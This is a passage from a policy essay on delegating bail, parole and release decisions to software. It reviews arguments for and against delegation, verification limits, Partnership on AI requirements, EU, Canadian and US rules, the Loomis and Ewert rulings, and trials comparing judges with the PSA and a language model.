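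Huq replies that automated decisions do have reasons, which people supplied when they chose the data, the inputs and the outcome to predict. The strength of this reply depends on the system's design. With a short points table like Kentucky's, a defendant can see exactly which facts produced his score. With a complex model, the designers may be able to explain why they included missed court dates but not why this particular defendant came out as high-risk. Huq adds that officials often act without giving reasons, as when the US Supreme Court declines to hear a case. This argument is weaker and does little to justify unexplained detention, since few people would accept a judge who jailed a defendant and refused to say why.

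Bryant reports that Vera wants a designated person or body to be responsible for each system and to check it regularly for errors and bias. Such oversight would work for the rule itself. A minister can answer for a rule that frees prisoners after a third of their sentence, just as legislators answer for a statute. Responsibility for individual decisions is harder to assign, because it makes little sense to blame an official who had no power to change the result. If the official has that power, the software no longer has the final say.

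### Calls for a ban

Fair Trials wants a law forbidding police, courts and other criminal justice authorities to use AI or automated decision-making to "predict, profile or assess people's risk or likelihood of 'criminal' behaviour." It says no lesser safeguard would be enough. The ban would cover scores that only advise a judge, because Fair Trials thinks a human reviewer may approve whatever the system produces.

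Software that makes no such predictions could stay in use under strict conditions. Independent testers would have to check it for bias before and after its introduction, its code would have to be open, and people would have to be told that a system had affected their case and have a clear way to challenge it. A release-date calculator could meet these conditions, but the PSA would be illegal.

Fair Trials has also taken a softer position. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence for Use in Criminal Justice Systems in the EU*, apparently an earlier paper, accepts that AI may inform detention decisions if its designers calibrate it to favour release and rigorous tests confirm that it reduces pre-trial detention.

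The ACLU of Washington says that the ACLU and over 100 other organisations oppose all pretrial risk assessment tools. Its main reasons are that criminal records reflect racial bias in policing and prosecution, and that judges may defer to a computer. These are largely factual claims, so better evidence could weaken them, but not an objection to punishing people for what they are predicted to do.

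The ACLU's branches have not always agreed. During the debate over SB 10, a 2018 California bail bill, the trade publication Government Technology quoted Natasha Minsker of the ACLU of California on what appears to be the same coalition's statement. She read it as a call for reforms to accompany any use of risk tools and said the bill was consistent with that.

Vera's position is more permissive. Bryant says that agencies should use AI only to shrink incarceration, and to aid human judgment rather than replace it. These conditions can conflict. A program that automatically freed everyone who had served the required time would reduce detention, but it would replace a human decision.

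The Pretrial Justice Institute once supported risk tools as part of bail reform, but in 2020 it said it had been wrong, and that successful reforms had depended on a commitment to jailing fewer people and not on any tool. *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, a reply from researchers, argues that the tools can help reduce detention for both white people and people of colour when officials use the results. Both claims may be true, since officials who want to release more people are presumably more willing to follow a recommendation to do so.

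Most objections to delegation have little force against a program that can only order release. The person it frees loses no liberty and needs no hearing, although a victim might want one. The danger is to the people it does not release, because a judge may treat that as evidence against them. Fair Trials' ban would allow such a program if it counted days served, but not if it used a risk score.

### What verification could settle

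Verification could address some of these complaints. Static analysis might show that a program never reads a parent's criminal record, and tests could check that every decision comes with the facts and points behind it. Validation could establish whether 40% of the people with a particular score reoffend in the county that uses the program. Neither could establish that 40% is high enough to justify detention, that the state may detain people for predicted conduct, or that a program is an acceptable substitute for a person who listens.

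Huq tentatively suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human one. It would require at least sound training data and compliance with common industry standards. He leaves open exactly what due process, privacy and equality would demand. Equality is especially difficult because common measures of fairness conflict. Cary Coglianese endorses the argument in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* and thinks people may eventually claim a right to machine decisions where these are better.

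Huq thinks machines are unsuitable where the data are inadequate or the decision has an ethical component, and he notes the objection that nobody has a good measure of a person's propensity for violence. Choosing how much risk justifies detention is an ethical decision, so his argument supports delegating the decision to a machine only after people have made that choice, and only if the rest of the decision is prediction.

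Jeremias Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, agrees that the existing European right has failed both to ensure accurate decisions and to protect dignity. He wants people involved before, after and above the automated process, with legal ways to shape and contest what it does, instead of a general right to have a human take part in each decision.

In arguing against the right, Huq also assumes that it needs a foundation in principle. Shany (2023) finds that lawmakers have justified new human rights by appealing to moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support. By that standard, a legislature could guarantee a human hearing before detention simply because the public strongly wants one, even if decisions became somewhat less accurate. The legislature could use evidence about judges and software to estimate how much accuracy would be lost.

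## The case for delegating only after verification, and what the law now requires

On the conditional view, an agency may let software make the final decision on custody or release only as far as independent evidence supports doing so. A prison service might let a program count days served, because outsiders can check the arithmetic, but refuse to let it decide which prisoners are dangerous. People who hold this view can leave open whether machines are generally better than judges, but they have to say what counts as evidence, who should gather it, and what happens to people in custody in the meantime.

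### Why inspecting finished software is not enough

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) argue in *Accountable Algorithms* that observers can be certain a system has some property only if its designers built it to guarantee that property. An agency that buys a finished system and then hires an auditor may be too late to get that certainty.

The argument starts with the limits of reading code. Heartbleed, a security flaw that threatened most internet users, came from a common programming error. It remained for two years in code that anyone could read, and leading commercial tools for finding such errors missed it. Reading a program also reveals little about its surroundings, such as the clock or the other software it relies on. If a system has learned its rule from data, its code shows the learning method but doesn't reveal the rule.

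Tests usually cover only a sample of inputs, but analysts can make them cover more by reading the code to find groups of inputs that the program treats identically, then testing one input from each group. This works well on some programs and badly on others.

Verification also has a mathematical limit. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will ever finish. Rice's theorem extends this to any non-trivial property of a program's behaviour. The theorem rules out one method that works on all programs, but some programs can still be checked after they are written. For example, a computer could check every input to a small release-date formula. Kroll and colleagues conclude that analysis of an existing program is inherently incomplete, which is too strong if it means that nobody can verify a program after it is written. They accept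 that testing can establish particular facts about restricted classes of programs. Design matters because it largely determines whether a program falls into such a class.

Suppose a legislature wants a guarantee that a bail program will never order detention. If the program can produce any instruction, reviewers have to rule out every path that leads to "detain". A designer could instead allow only two outputs, "release" and "send to a judge". Then no input can produce a detention order, and reviewers need only check the small piece of code that passes on the output. Computer scientists call a property that holds for every input an invariant.

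Design can also help an agency prove that it followed its own rule. For procedural regularity, Kroll and colleagues want four guarantees:

- The agency used the same rule for every decision.
- It fixed and recorded the rule before it knew whom the rule would affect.
- Anyone with the rule and the inputs can reproduce the decision.
- No interested party controlled any random choice.

Publishing the code provides none of these, because the agency could run different code and alter its logs. The paper proposes cryptographic commitments, which work like sealed envelopes, to fix a rule in advance without publishing it.

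There is also a legal reason to act early. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion test because minority candidates passed at about half the rate of white candidates. The court did not object to designing a test to be fair before giving it. *Ricci* concerned employment, so it applies to custody only by analogy, but it suggests that an agency may have trouble correcting discriminatory results after people have received them.

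A program could satisfy all four guarantees and still apply a bad rule, such as detaining everyone under 25. Programmers also can't expect the law to fully define a phrase like "danger to the public". Legislators leave statutes vague because they can't agree on details, can't foresee every case, or want officials to experiment. Kroll and colleagues therefore advise designers to make each decision reviewable, so that a court can later see which rule produced it and decide whether that rule was lawful.

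### Ten requirements for risk scores

The Partnership on AI's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* deals mainly with whether a risk score should be used at all. The Partnership is a nonprofit that had over 80 members at the time, including technology companies, campaign groups and university laboratories. Its staff and partners wrote the report while California's SB 10, which would have required courts to use risk scores at the bail stage, awaited a referendum. They set out ten minimum requirements and said that no existing tool would meet proper standards on all of them.

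The first of three requirements about data and statistics is that the data must measure what the tool claims to predict. Designers use arrests as a stand-in for crimes, but US police arrest black people for marijuana possession much more often than white people, although the two groups use it at similar rates. Data on missed court dates mix people who fled with people who had no transport. The report suggests using victim surveys to correct arrest data, but statisticians would also need an accepted way to check whether the correction had worked. The Partnership knew of no tool built with data corrected this way.

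Designers must also measure and reduce bias. Leaving out race isn't enough, because other facts may stand in for it. Designers also have to choose a definition of fairness, and testing can't show which one the law should require. Suppose 60% of people rated "high" reoffend and 20% of those rated "low" do, in each of two groups of 100 people. The score means the same thing in both groups. But if it rates 50 people high in the first group and 10 in the second, then 20 of the 60 people who would not reoffend in the first group receive a high rating (33%), compared with 4 of 76 in the second (5%).

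The remaining statistical requirement is that a tool should not merge different predictions into one score. Someone likely to miss court may need a reminder or a lift, but neither would do much to reduce a risk of violence. The PSA meets this requirement because it gives separate scores.

Three more requirements are that the people who use a score should be able to understand how the tool reached it, see how uncertain it is, and receive training in its limits. On the PTRA, a five-level scale, only 35% of the defendants at the top level missed court or were rearrested before trial, though a judge might reasonably take that level to mean a risk of 81% to 100%. A 60% estimate is much less informative if the plausible range is 30% to 90% than if it is 55% to 65%. With full delegation no judge would read the score, but defendants and their lawyers would still need this information. The program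 could also send a case to a judge whenever the range was too wide.

The last four requirements concern government:

- Policymakers, not toolmakers, should make the policy choices, including how much risk justifies detention.
- Researchers should have access to the training data, the design and the model, with no exception for trade secrets.
- Agencies should keep unalterable records, so that auditors can recalculate a score and defendants can contest it.
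- An independent body should oversee regular published audits, and its members should include statisticians, judges, public defenders and people who have been in prison.

These would be hard to meet in practice. When some of the Partnership's members tried to assess SB 10, they couldn't find adequate data on the people in jail awaiting trial in California, or estimate how the choice of thresholds would change their number.

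However, the list does not specifically require proof that the code carries out the published design, or a search of the code for malicious behaviour. An agency could validate an excellent model and then run a faulty or sabotaged copy. The methods that Kroll and colleagues describe address part of that problem, so the two sets of conditions should be applied together.

The Partnership on AI would also compare a tool with other possible reforms, not just with existing judges, wherever policymakers could choose those reforms instead. Under this harder test, Laqueur and Copus's ranking, for example, would have to do better than both New York's parole board and a policy of releasing everyone at their minimum term.

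Many of the Partnership's members feared that officials would set standards that were easy to meet. This is a serious problem for the conditional view. Once the law allows verified software to decide, suppliers that want sales and agencies that want to save time both have reason to prefer a low standard, while the people with the strongest interest in a high standard are mostly in custody.

### Automatic release, but no automatic detention

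The Partnership on AI says that jurisdictions might reasonably use scores to release more people automatically before trial, but that nobody should be detained, or kept in detention, on a score alone. Anyone the software does not release should have a timely individual hearing.

An overwhelming majority of the experts consulted agreed that current tools were not ready to support detention without such a hearing, but they disagreed about whether better tools ever could be. Some thought the problem was the data, which might improve, while others had objections that no improvement would remove. The rule has a practical advantage because people on both sides of that disagreement can support it.

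A program that can only release people can still increase the total time people spend in jail, because anyone it doesn't release stays in a cell until a judge sees them. Suppose police arrest 1,000 people a month and each waits one day in jail to see a judge, for a total of 1,000 days. A program then starts releasing 600 of them immediately. Because the court now has fewer cases, it cuts its bail sittings, and the other 400 people wait three days each. The total rises to 1,200 days.

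Immigration systems provide real examples of this effect. Palmiotto describes a tool that the UK Home Office has used since 2019 to find sham marriages. It sorts engaged couples into green and red groups. Officials could interview couples in the red group, visit their homes and delay their weddings for up to 70 days. The tool did not refuse anyone permission to marry, but a red rating could still do a lot of harm. The EU's travel authorisation system, ETIAS, has a similar design. Applicants with no match against its databases and risk rules get permission automatically, and officials examine everyone else.

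Besides the delay, judges may hold it against defendants that the program did not release them. Hiding the score wouldn't solve this, because if the program screens everybody, the judge knows that it did not release any of the defendants who appear in court. Release can also be burdensome, since a program that automatically frees people with electronic tags may tag someone whom a judge would have released without one.

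The rule therefore needs to cover what happens to people the program does not release. The Partnership on AI recognises that their hearing must be prompt, and notes that many US jurisdictions limit detention without a hearing to 24 or 48 hours. A stronger rule would release the person if the deadline passed without a hearing, so that a delay could not prolong detention. At the hearing, the state would still have to justify detention, and could not use the program's failure to release the person as a reason. An agency should also measure waiting times and outcomes for people the program does not release, since counting only automatic releases would make the system in the example look like a success.

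Louisiana's TIGER score fails even the weaker version, because it denies people the parole hearing that could release them.

### What binding rules require

Few laws follow either proposal closely. In Europe, the Artificial Intelligence Act puts duties on "high-risk" systems, but an amendment has just postponed many of those duties. According to the National Law Review, the duties for law enforcement systems and others on the same list will apply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide to the amendment, says the amendment rolled back nothing already in force and expanded the list of banned practices from eight to ten. The existing ban on some kinds of crime prediction should therefore still stand.

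The table compares the main rules. The Canadian and US entries use the original texts, from 2019 and 2025 respectively. Canada has since revised its directive, and the US memorandum may also have changed.

| Rule | What triggers it | What it requires | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, crime-prediction ban | Predicting that someone will offend solely from profiling or personality traits | Nothing can make the use lawful | National authorities |
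| EU AI Act, high-risk duties (from December 2027) | Listed uses of AI, including in law enforcement and migration | Risk management, suitable data, documentation and human oversight | Usually the company that supplies the system |
| EU Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | A solely automated decision with adverse legal or significant effects | Authorisation by law, with safeguards that include human intervention | Data protection authorities and courts |
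| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | A federal department's use of software to make or support an administrative decision | An impact assessment and bias testing; at higher impact levels, also expert review and a human final decision | The department, with expert reviewers at higher levels |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | A federal agency's use of AI as a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety | Testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal | The agency itself |

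The EU ban is narrower than the one Fair Trials wants. It applies to predictions based "solely" on profiling or personality, and exempts systems that help a person assess from objective, verifiable facts whether someone was involved in a crime. A court that detained people on a personality score alone would probably break the ban, but a judge could probably weigh a reoffending score alongside evidence about the case without breaking it.

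For high-risk systems, the main weakness is self-assessment. Palmiotto explains that in most cases suppliers assess their own systems, declare that they comply and attach the EU's CE mark. Kroll and colleagues describe a radiation machine that was approved on the strength of its manufacturer's claims, after which a subtle software bug led to six accidents and three deaths. Self-assessment may produce useful documents, but it doesn't provide the independent evidence that the conditional view calls for.

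Suppliers also judge whether their own listed systems are exempt from these duties. A system is exempt if it does not materially influence a decision, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The exemption excludes systems that profile people, so it should not apply to risk scores. Release-date calculators are the easiest of these programs to verify, and an error in one can add months to a sentence, but the Act may not cover them at all. It defines AI as software that infers how to produce its outputs, and a calculator only carries out steps that people wrote.

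Article 11 comes close to the release-only rule because it covers only decisions with adverse or significant effects. A program that frees a defendant hardly harms him, though a lawyer could argue that declining to free him is itself an adverse decision. Palmiotto notes, however, that migration decisions usually fall under the EU's general data protection law, whose restriction on automated decisions is not limited to adverse ones. An automatic release from immigration custody might therefore need specific legal authority, while one from a police cell would not. Neither law requires anyone to test the software's accuracy before using it to decide.

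The Canadian directive comes closest to scaling the evidence required to the potential harm. Departments rate a system's likely impact on a four-level scale, and the requirements increase with each level. Detention would presumably rate near the top, where the directive's original text required a human to make the final decision. The directive does not bind provincial courts, which handle most bail cases.

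The US memorandum has a similar limit. It binds federal agencies, including those that run federal prisons and immigration detention, but not the state and county authorities that make most American bail and parole decisions. It would not apply to Louisiana's parole rule or Michigan's pilot.

Federal law provides for repeated validation of one risk score. The First Step Act of 2018 ordered the Attorney General to develop a system for classifying federal prisoners by their risk of reoffending. The resulting tool, PATTERN, is reviewed every year. According to the US Department of Justice, the 2022 review found that prisoners' risk levels often changed between their first and last assessments for reasons other than aging. The objection that prisoners cannot earn a better score therefore has less force against PATTERN.

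The department's 2024 recommendations go further than the memorandum in several respects. The department wanted agencies to test a tool on the population they would use it on, compare its predictions with those of humans or an earlier model, introduce it in phases, and have someone independent of the developer review it. It opposed secret models and thresholds that policymakers couldn't change. It also said risk tools should not displace human decisions, so even a tool that passed all these tests would only inform them. The recommendations never bound state courts, and President Trump revoked the executive order behind them in January 2025.

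The rules in the table mostly regulate how an agency adopts software. None requires a formal proof or sets a numerical threshold for accuracy, which leaves the agency or supplier to judge whether the results are good enough.

### What two courts required

Courts have also had to decide whether officials may use tools that nobody has properly checked. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the six-year prison sentence of Eric Loomis, whom the commercial tool COMPAS had rated high-risk. Loomis objected that the company kept its formula secret, that the score described groups rather than him, and that it factored in his sex.

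The court upheld the sentence. It allowed judges to consider COMPAS, but not to use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The score also could not be the determining factor in whether an offender could be supervised safely in the community. Judges had to give reasons other than the score for the sentences they imposed. Reports containing a score had to carry written warnings, including that the formula was secret, that the score relied on group data, that some studies suggested it rated minority offenders as risky disproportionately often, and that nobody had yet completed a validation study in Wisconsin.

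The ruling therefore forbids judges from delegating the decision to a tool but lets them take advice from a secret one that has not been validated locally. The court thought it enough that Loomis could check the answers and records that went into his score, although he could not see how the formula weighed them. The Partnership on AI doubts that the warnings do much good, because judges may stop noticing text that appears on every report and because the warnings do not explain how to allow for the tool's limits. A judge who reads that a score may be wrong for some groups still doesn't know whether to raise or lower it, or by how much.

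The Supreme Court of Canada put more responsibility on the agency in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018). Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences, challenged tools that the federal prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending, arguing that nobody had shown they worked for Indigenous prisoners. A Canadian statute requires the service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about prisoners is as accurate as possible.

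The majority held that the service had broken that duty. The service had known for years of concerns that the tools might be less accurate for Indigenous prisoners, but had kept using them without checking whether they were. Ewert did not have to prove that his own scores were wrong. The ruling is much closer to the conditional view than *Loomis* is, because the absence of evidence counted against the agency rather than the prisoner.

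The court declared that the service had breached the statute, but it did not find that the tools were biased or order the service to stop using them. It rejected Ewert's constitutional claims and left the service to decide whether to research the tools, change them or abandon them. The duty came from the wording of one Canadian law, so the ruling is of limited help to prisoners where the legislature has imposed nothing similar.

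## Whether judges, algorithms or the two together decide better

Researchers have used bail decisions in New York City, Wisconsin and Utah to test whether software makes fewer mistakes than judges. They reached different answers, partly because the courts differ and partly because each team counts mistakes in its own way. Each team also had to deal with selective labels.

### The people whose behaviour nobody sees

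Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants, releases 70 and detains 30. Police later arrest 14 of the 70. A program would also have released 70 people, but 10 of them would have been defendants the judge detained, in place of 10 the judge released.

Court records provide only half of the information needed for the comparison. If 6 of the 10 people the program would have detained were among those arrested, it would have prevented 6 arrests. But the program would also have released 10 people the judge jailed, and the records can't show how many of them would have been arrested. If 2 would have been, the total falls from 14 arrests to 10. If all 10 would have been, it rises to 18. The program may therefore be much better than the judge or clearly worse, and even perfect records would not show which.

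In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes encountering the same problem while advising a company that made small loans, as a graduate student. Where the software was stricter than the loan officers, repayment records showed whether it was right. Where it was more lenient, the officers had made no loan, so there was no repayment to check. In both lending and bail, information is missing about the people who would benefit from more lenient software.

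The usual remedy is to assume that detained people would have behaved like released people of the same age, with the same charge and record. If the decision-maker noticed something alarming that isn't in the data, this assumption makes the program look safer than it is, as with Laqueur and Copus's parole model.

### New York's bail judges

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig and colleagues avoided some of this guesswork. They trained a model on New York City arrests from 2008 to 2013, using facts such as the defendant's age, current charge and criminal history. The model estimated the chance that a defendant would miss court, because that was the only risk New York law allowed bail judges to consider.

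Their check relies on some judges being more lenient than others, although cases reach them more or less at random. Suppose two judges each get 100 similar defendants, and the lenient judge releases 90 while the strict one releases 80. The program then picks, from the lenient judge's 90, the 10 it considers riskiest and would detain. Because all 90 were released, their behaviour is on record, and nobody has to guess what a jailed person would have done. Each group now has 80 people free. If 16 of the strict judge's 80 miss court but only 12 of the program's 80 do, the program has chosen better whom to detain.

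Strict judges were poor at choosing which additional defendants to detain. They drew them from across the whole range of predicted risk instead of detaining the next-riskiest. Judges also released nearly half of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released then missed court.

The check can show only what happens when a program detains more people than a lenient judge did. It can't test what happens when a program releases someone whom even the lenient judge detained. The study's best-known figures go beyond what the check can show, because they come from a simulation that re-ranked everybody and filled in the missing outcomes from similar people who had been released. These figures are the 24.7% cut in crime that Sunstein cites and a cut of up to 41.9% in the number of people in jail with no increase in crime. The team also estimated that every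 category of crime would fall, and that a court could reduce racial disparities at the same time.

The team uses "crime" in those two figures to mean missing court. The figures are therefore less dramatic than they sound, because a text message or a lift might prevent many missed hearings for far less money than a jail cell. The study is good evidence that a model can rank defendants better than New York's judges did. But no court followed the model, so the study does not show what would happen if judges saw the ranking or if an agency let the model decide.

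### A trial in Dane County

A randomised trial can show what judges do with a score. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges at a defendant's first hearing choose between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires no deposit. In a random half of cases, the judge received the PSA's scores and recommendation. The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, from about 40% of the cases in the trial, and the researchers present it as an illustration of their method, not as the final result.

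They define a mistake by what the defendant would do on a signature bond. A false positive is setting cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble, and a false negative is giving a signature bond to someone who then gets into trouble. The misclassification rate is the share of all cases with either mistake.

Random assignment makes it possible to measure a change in false positives, even though selective labels prevent anyone from counting them. Suppose defendants are randomly divided into two groups of 1,000, one for a judge working alone and one for a judge with the score. Both groups then contain about the same number of people who would get into trouble on release, though nobody knows that number. The judge releases 750 people in each group. Working alone, the judge releases 150 who get into trouble and 600 who do not. With the score, the figures are 130 and 620. False negatives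 have fallen by 20. The judge has also released 20 more harmless people, so 20 fewer of them face cash bail, and false positives have fallen by 20 as well. The score has reduced the total number of mistakes by 40, although the total itself remains unknown.

D'Amour shows that the whole comparison depends on two things a court can observe. Write *F* for the share of defendants who are released and then get into trouble, and *R* for the share released. Let ℓ be the cost of a false positive when a false negative costs 1. Then:

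change in cost = (1 + ℓ) × change in *F* − ℓ × change in *R*

In the example, *F* falls by 2 percentage points and *R* stays the same. If both mistakes are equally bad, ℓ is 1 and the weighted total of mistakes falls by 4 points, or 40 cases in 1,000. The method assumes that showing the judge the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision. That assumption would fail if judges told defendants their scores and this changed how defendants behaved.

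The PSA had little effect on the accuracy of the judge's decisions in Dane County. When the judge saw it, the share of decisions that agreed with its recommendation rose from 69.9% to 75.5%. But the judge set cash bail about equally often, in 25.6% of cases with the PSA and 25.2% without it. The misclassification rate did not change significantly for missed court dates, new arrests or arrests for violence, and the estimates were precise enough to make a large benefit unlikely.

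### The PSA without a judge

No case in Dane County was decided by the PSA alone, but the researchers know what it recommended in every case and can work out limits on how well it would have done.

In 943 cases the judge did not see the PSA's recommendation, and the two agreed in 659 of them. In 195, the PSA recommended cash bail but the judge gave a signature bond, so there is a record of how those defendants behaved on one. In the other 89, the judge set cash bail where the PSA recommended a signature bond, and nobody knows how those defendants would have behaved on a signature bond.

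Suppose the PSA was right about all 89, which is the best case for it. Among the 195, it was right only about those who got into trouble. If 53 of them did, the PSA made 142 mistakes in that group and the judge made 53. That difference of 89 cancels the PSA's advantage in the other group, so both made the same number of mistakes overall. The PSA therefore does as well as the judge only if at least 27% of the 195 got into trouble. Across the whole trial, 5% of defendants were arrested for violence, 18% missed court and 25% faced a new arrest of any kind. The PSA is very unlikely to have matched the judge on violence, whatever the 89 would have done, but either could have done better on new arrests.

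Ben-Michael and colleagues used both halves of the trial, adjusted for the defendants' characteristics and allowed for chance, and reached a similar result. The PSA alone would have produced substantially more false positives than the judge on all three outcomes, and its misclassification rate for violence was significantly higher. The pattern was particularly strong for non-white defendants. The judge and the PSA generally did not differ significantly on false negatives.

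Which system is better depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. For missed court dates, the evidence favoured the judge if a needless cash bail order was at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed hearing. For violence, it favoured the judge if a needless order was at least 0.35 times as bad as a violent arrest. For someone who thinks a violent arrest is as bad as ten needless bail orders, the trial doesn't show which system is better. The researchers tried ratios from 0.01 to 100, and the evidence didn't favour the PSA at any of them.

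This way of counting treats setting cash bail needlessly and releasing someone who is then arrested for violence as equally bad mistakes. Because violence is rare, releasing everyone has a lower error rate than either the judge or the PSA. If about 5% of defendants would have been arrested for violence with everyone released, a court that gave everybody a signature bond would misclassify about 5% of cases. The judge set cash bail in 25% of cases, which by this standard was needless in at least 20% of all cases. The PSA recommended it in about 36%, which was needless in at least 31% of all cases.

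The trial is therefore stronger evidence against the PSA's recommendations than against its scores. Dane County's table converted those scores into recommendations for cash bail more often than the judge wanted to impose it. The same scores might have produced better recommendations with a more lenient table. The New York study compared a model with judges at equal release rates, so it tested which ranked defendants better. The Dane County comparison tests the ranking and the cut-off together, and an agency that delegated decisions would have to get both right.

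### A language model in the judge's place

The researchers also tried Llama 3, an open language model that Meta released in 2024. They told it to act as a Dane County judge, gave it the facts the PSA uses, and asked for a decision with reasons. They warned it about both unnecessary jailing and the risks of release, and fixed its settings so that the same prompt always produced the same answer.

Llama 3 was harsher than the judge. It produced substantially more false positives in every group the researchers examined and had a higher misclassification rate overall, while its false negatives generally did not differ significantly from the judge's. Much stronger models have appeared since, so this result is poor evidence of how a current one would perform. Llama 3 also received only a list of facts, without the arguments the judge heard at the hearing. A fair test of a newer model would include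 those arguments and would have to account for the possibility that defendants learn what to write to get a favorable output.

The best mixture of judge and PSA was hardly better than the judge alone. The researchers looked for a rule, based on the three scores, for when to show the judge the PSA. For new arrests, the best rule showed it only for defendants with fairly high scores and the warning flag for violence. This would have reduced mistakes by about 1 per 100 cases. A rule for when the judge should simply follow the PSA would have reduced them by even less, 0.4 per 100 cases on cautious assumptions.

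### Utah, where the PSA was the lenient one

Imai and colleagues ran a similar trial in Utah, with 9,855 first arrests across four counties. The table shows how often judges chose release without cash bail and how often the PSA recommended it, calculated from the two trials' published figures.

| | Dane County, judge alone | Dane County, judge with PSA | Utah, judge alone | Utah, judge with PSA |
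|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSA recommended release | 64% | 65% | 66% | 64% |
| Judge ordered release | 75% | 74% | 18% | 24% |
| Judge and PSA agreed | 70% | 76% | 42% | 48% |

The PSA recommended release for about two thirds of defendants in both Dane County and Utah. It was harsher than the judge in Dane County and much more lenient than the judges in Utah because the judges differed so widely. The two rates may be similar partly by coincidence, since the defendants differed and each place has its own table for turning scores into recommendations. Even so, the PSA can't be called harsher or more lenient than judges in general.

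Utah's judges may have had reasons to be severe. They decided without a hearing, so nobody could vouch for the defendant, and a later hearing could change their decision. Some may have used cash bail to hold the defendant until that hearing.

Seeing the PSA raised agreement by about six percentage points, much as it did in Dane County. In Utah this made the judges more lenient, since most of their disagreements with the PSA came from setting cash bail against its advice. Whether the extra releases were an improvement depends on what bail achieves, and here Imai and colleagues depart from the Dane County method. They sort defendants into four types:

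- "safe" defendants, whom police would not arrest again whether or not the judge set bail
- "preventable" cases, where bail would stop an offence
- "hopeless" cases, where an arrest would follow either way
- "backlash" cases, where bail itself would lead to an arrest, perhaps because the defendant loses a job

Nobody can tell which type a particular defendant is, because each person gets only one decision. But under certain assumptions about costs, a court needs to know only two probabilities. Write *p*₀ for the chance of arrest after release and *p*₁ for the chance of arrest after cash bail. Let an arrest after release cost 1, an arrest after bail cost *k*, and bail itself cost *c*. In the simplest version, bail is worth imposing when:

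*p*₀ − *k* × *p*₁ > *c*

An ordinary risk score in effect sets *k* to zero, which ignores arrests that happen despite bail. Suppose a defendant's chance of arrest is 40% after release and 35% after bail, and the court counts setting bail as a fifth as bad as an arrest. With *k* at zero, the court compares 0.40 with 0.20 and sets bail. With *k* at 1, it compares the 0.05 reduction in risk from bail with 0.20 and releases the defendant. The full method can also add a penalty for regret, such as when a judge sets bail for somebody who would not have been arrested without it.

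The more harm cash bail is assumed to do, the wider the range of assumptions under which judges with the PSA did better than judges alone. Adding some penalty for needless bail widened the range further, though the effect faded as the penalty grew. For some combinations of these assumptions, the data do not show which was better. So the PSA helped in Utah if cash bail is harmful and often needless, which is a reasonable assumption, but the trial did not test it.

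Imai and colleagues also provide a formula for evaluating the PSA on its own, though their main results concern judges with and without it, and a new rule fitted to the data. In the raw figures for cases where judges did not see the PSA, 14.0% of defendants given cash bail contrary to its recommendation were arrested within two years, compared with 17.4% of those released contrary to its recommendation. The judges seem to have been tougher on the safer group. But bail may have lowered the 14.0% figure, because defendants cannot be arrested for a new offence outside while they are in jail.

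The fitted rule uses the answers to at most two questions about each defendant. As the researchers gave more weight to cash bail and regret, the judges' results worsened much more sharply than the rule's. This comparison favors the rule because the researchers fitted a new version for each set of weights, while the judges decided once and could not have known how their decisions would be scored.

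The method also requires the researchers to have accounted for everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the defendant's later behaviour. This is more plausible in Utah than elsewhere, because judges worked from files that the researchers obtained. But the police statements are free text, and the researchers used a language model and a neural network to reduce them to a short set of numbers. If those numbers left out a detail that worried the judge, the estimates could be wrong. The trial also excluded people whose out-of-state records the software could not read.

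### Whether judges correct the software's mistakes

Many laws and policies rely on an official to catch the software's mistakes, which assumes that overrides are mostly right. In a 2023 paper, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang tested this assumption on bail decisions by comparing judges' overrides with what the algorithm would have done. They used differences in leniency between judges to deal with selective labels.

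About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these judges did no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to rely more on relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to react less to striking events.

This is compatible with the Dane County result, where the judge did better than the PSA largely by being more lenient than its strict recommendations, which does not require skill at spotting exceptions. Ben-Michael and colleagues looked for that skill and found no significant evidence that seeing the PSA helped the judge override it correctly.

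To let only the best 10% of judges override the algorithm, an agency would first have to identify them, and a judge with few overrides may look skilled through luck. Selective labels are again a problem, because the agency would see the bad releases among a judge's overrides but not the needless detentions.

The timing of the advice may also matter. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes two experiments in which people judged legal cases from testimony. When the AI's assessment was wrong, participants who gave their own judgment before seeing it stayed closer to the testimony than those who saw it first. When the assessment was right, seeing it first appeared to help in the smaller experiment, but there was no significant difference in the larger one. These were not detention decisions by working judges, but the result suggests that having judges record a provisional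 decision before they open the score would be a simple precaution.

Overrides can also undo a reform. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), by Megan Stevenson, examined more than a million Kentucky criminal cases to study a 2011 state law that made a risk score a mandatory part of bail decisions. Judges at first substantially changed the kind of bail they set, but releases rose only a little, and the changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime by people awaiting trial increased. After accounting for different trends in different regions, Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention.

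Kentucky's experience shows that a score's accuracy can matter less than what judges do with it. Stevenson's study cannot settle whether the state should have removed the judges' discretion, as a supporter of delegation could argue. The few extra releases led to some extra offending, and the study does not show whether following the score more strictly would have led to more releases with the same amount of extra offending per release or a larger amount.

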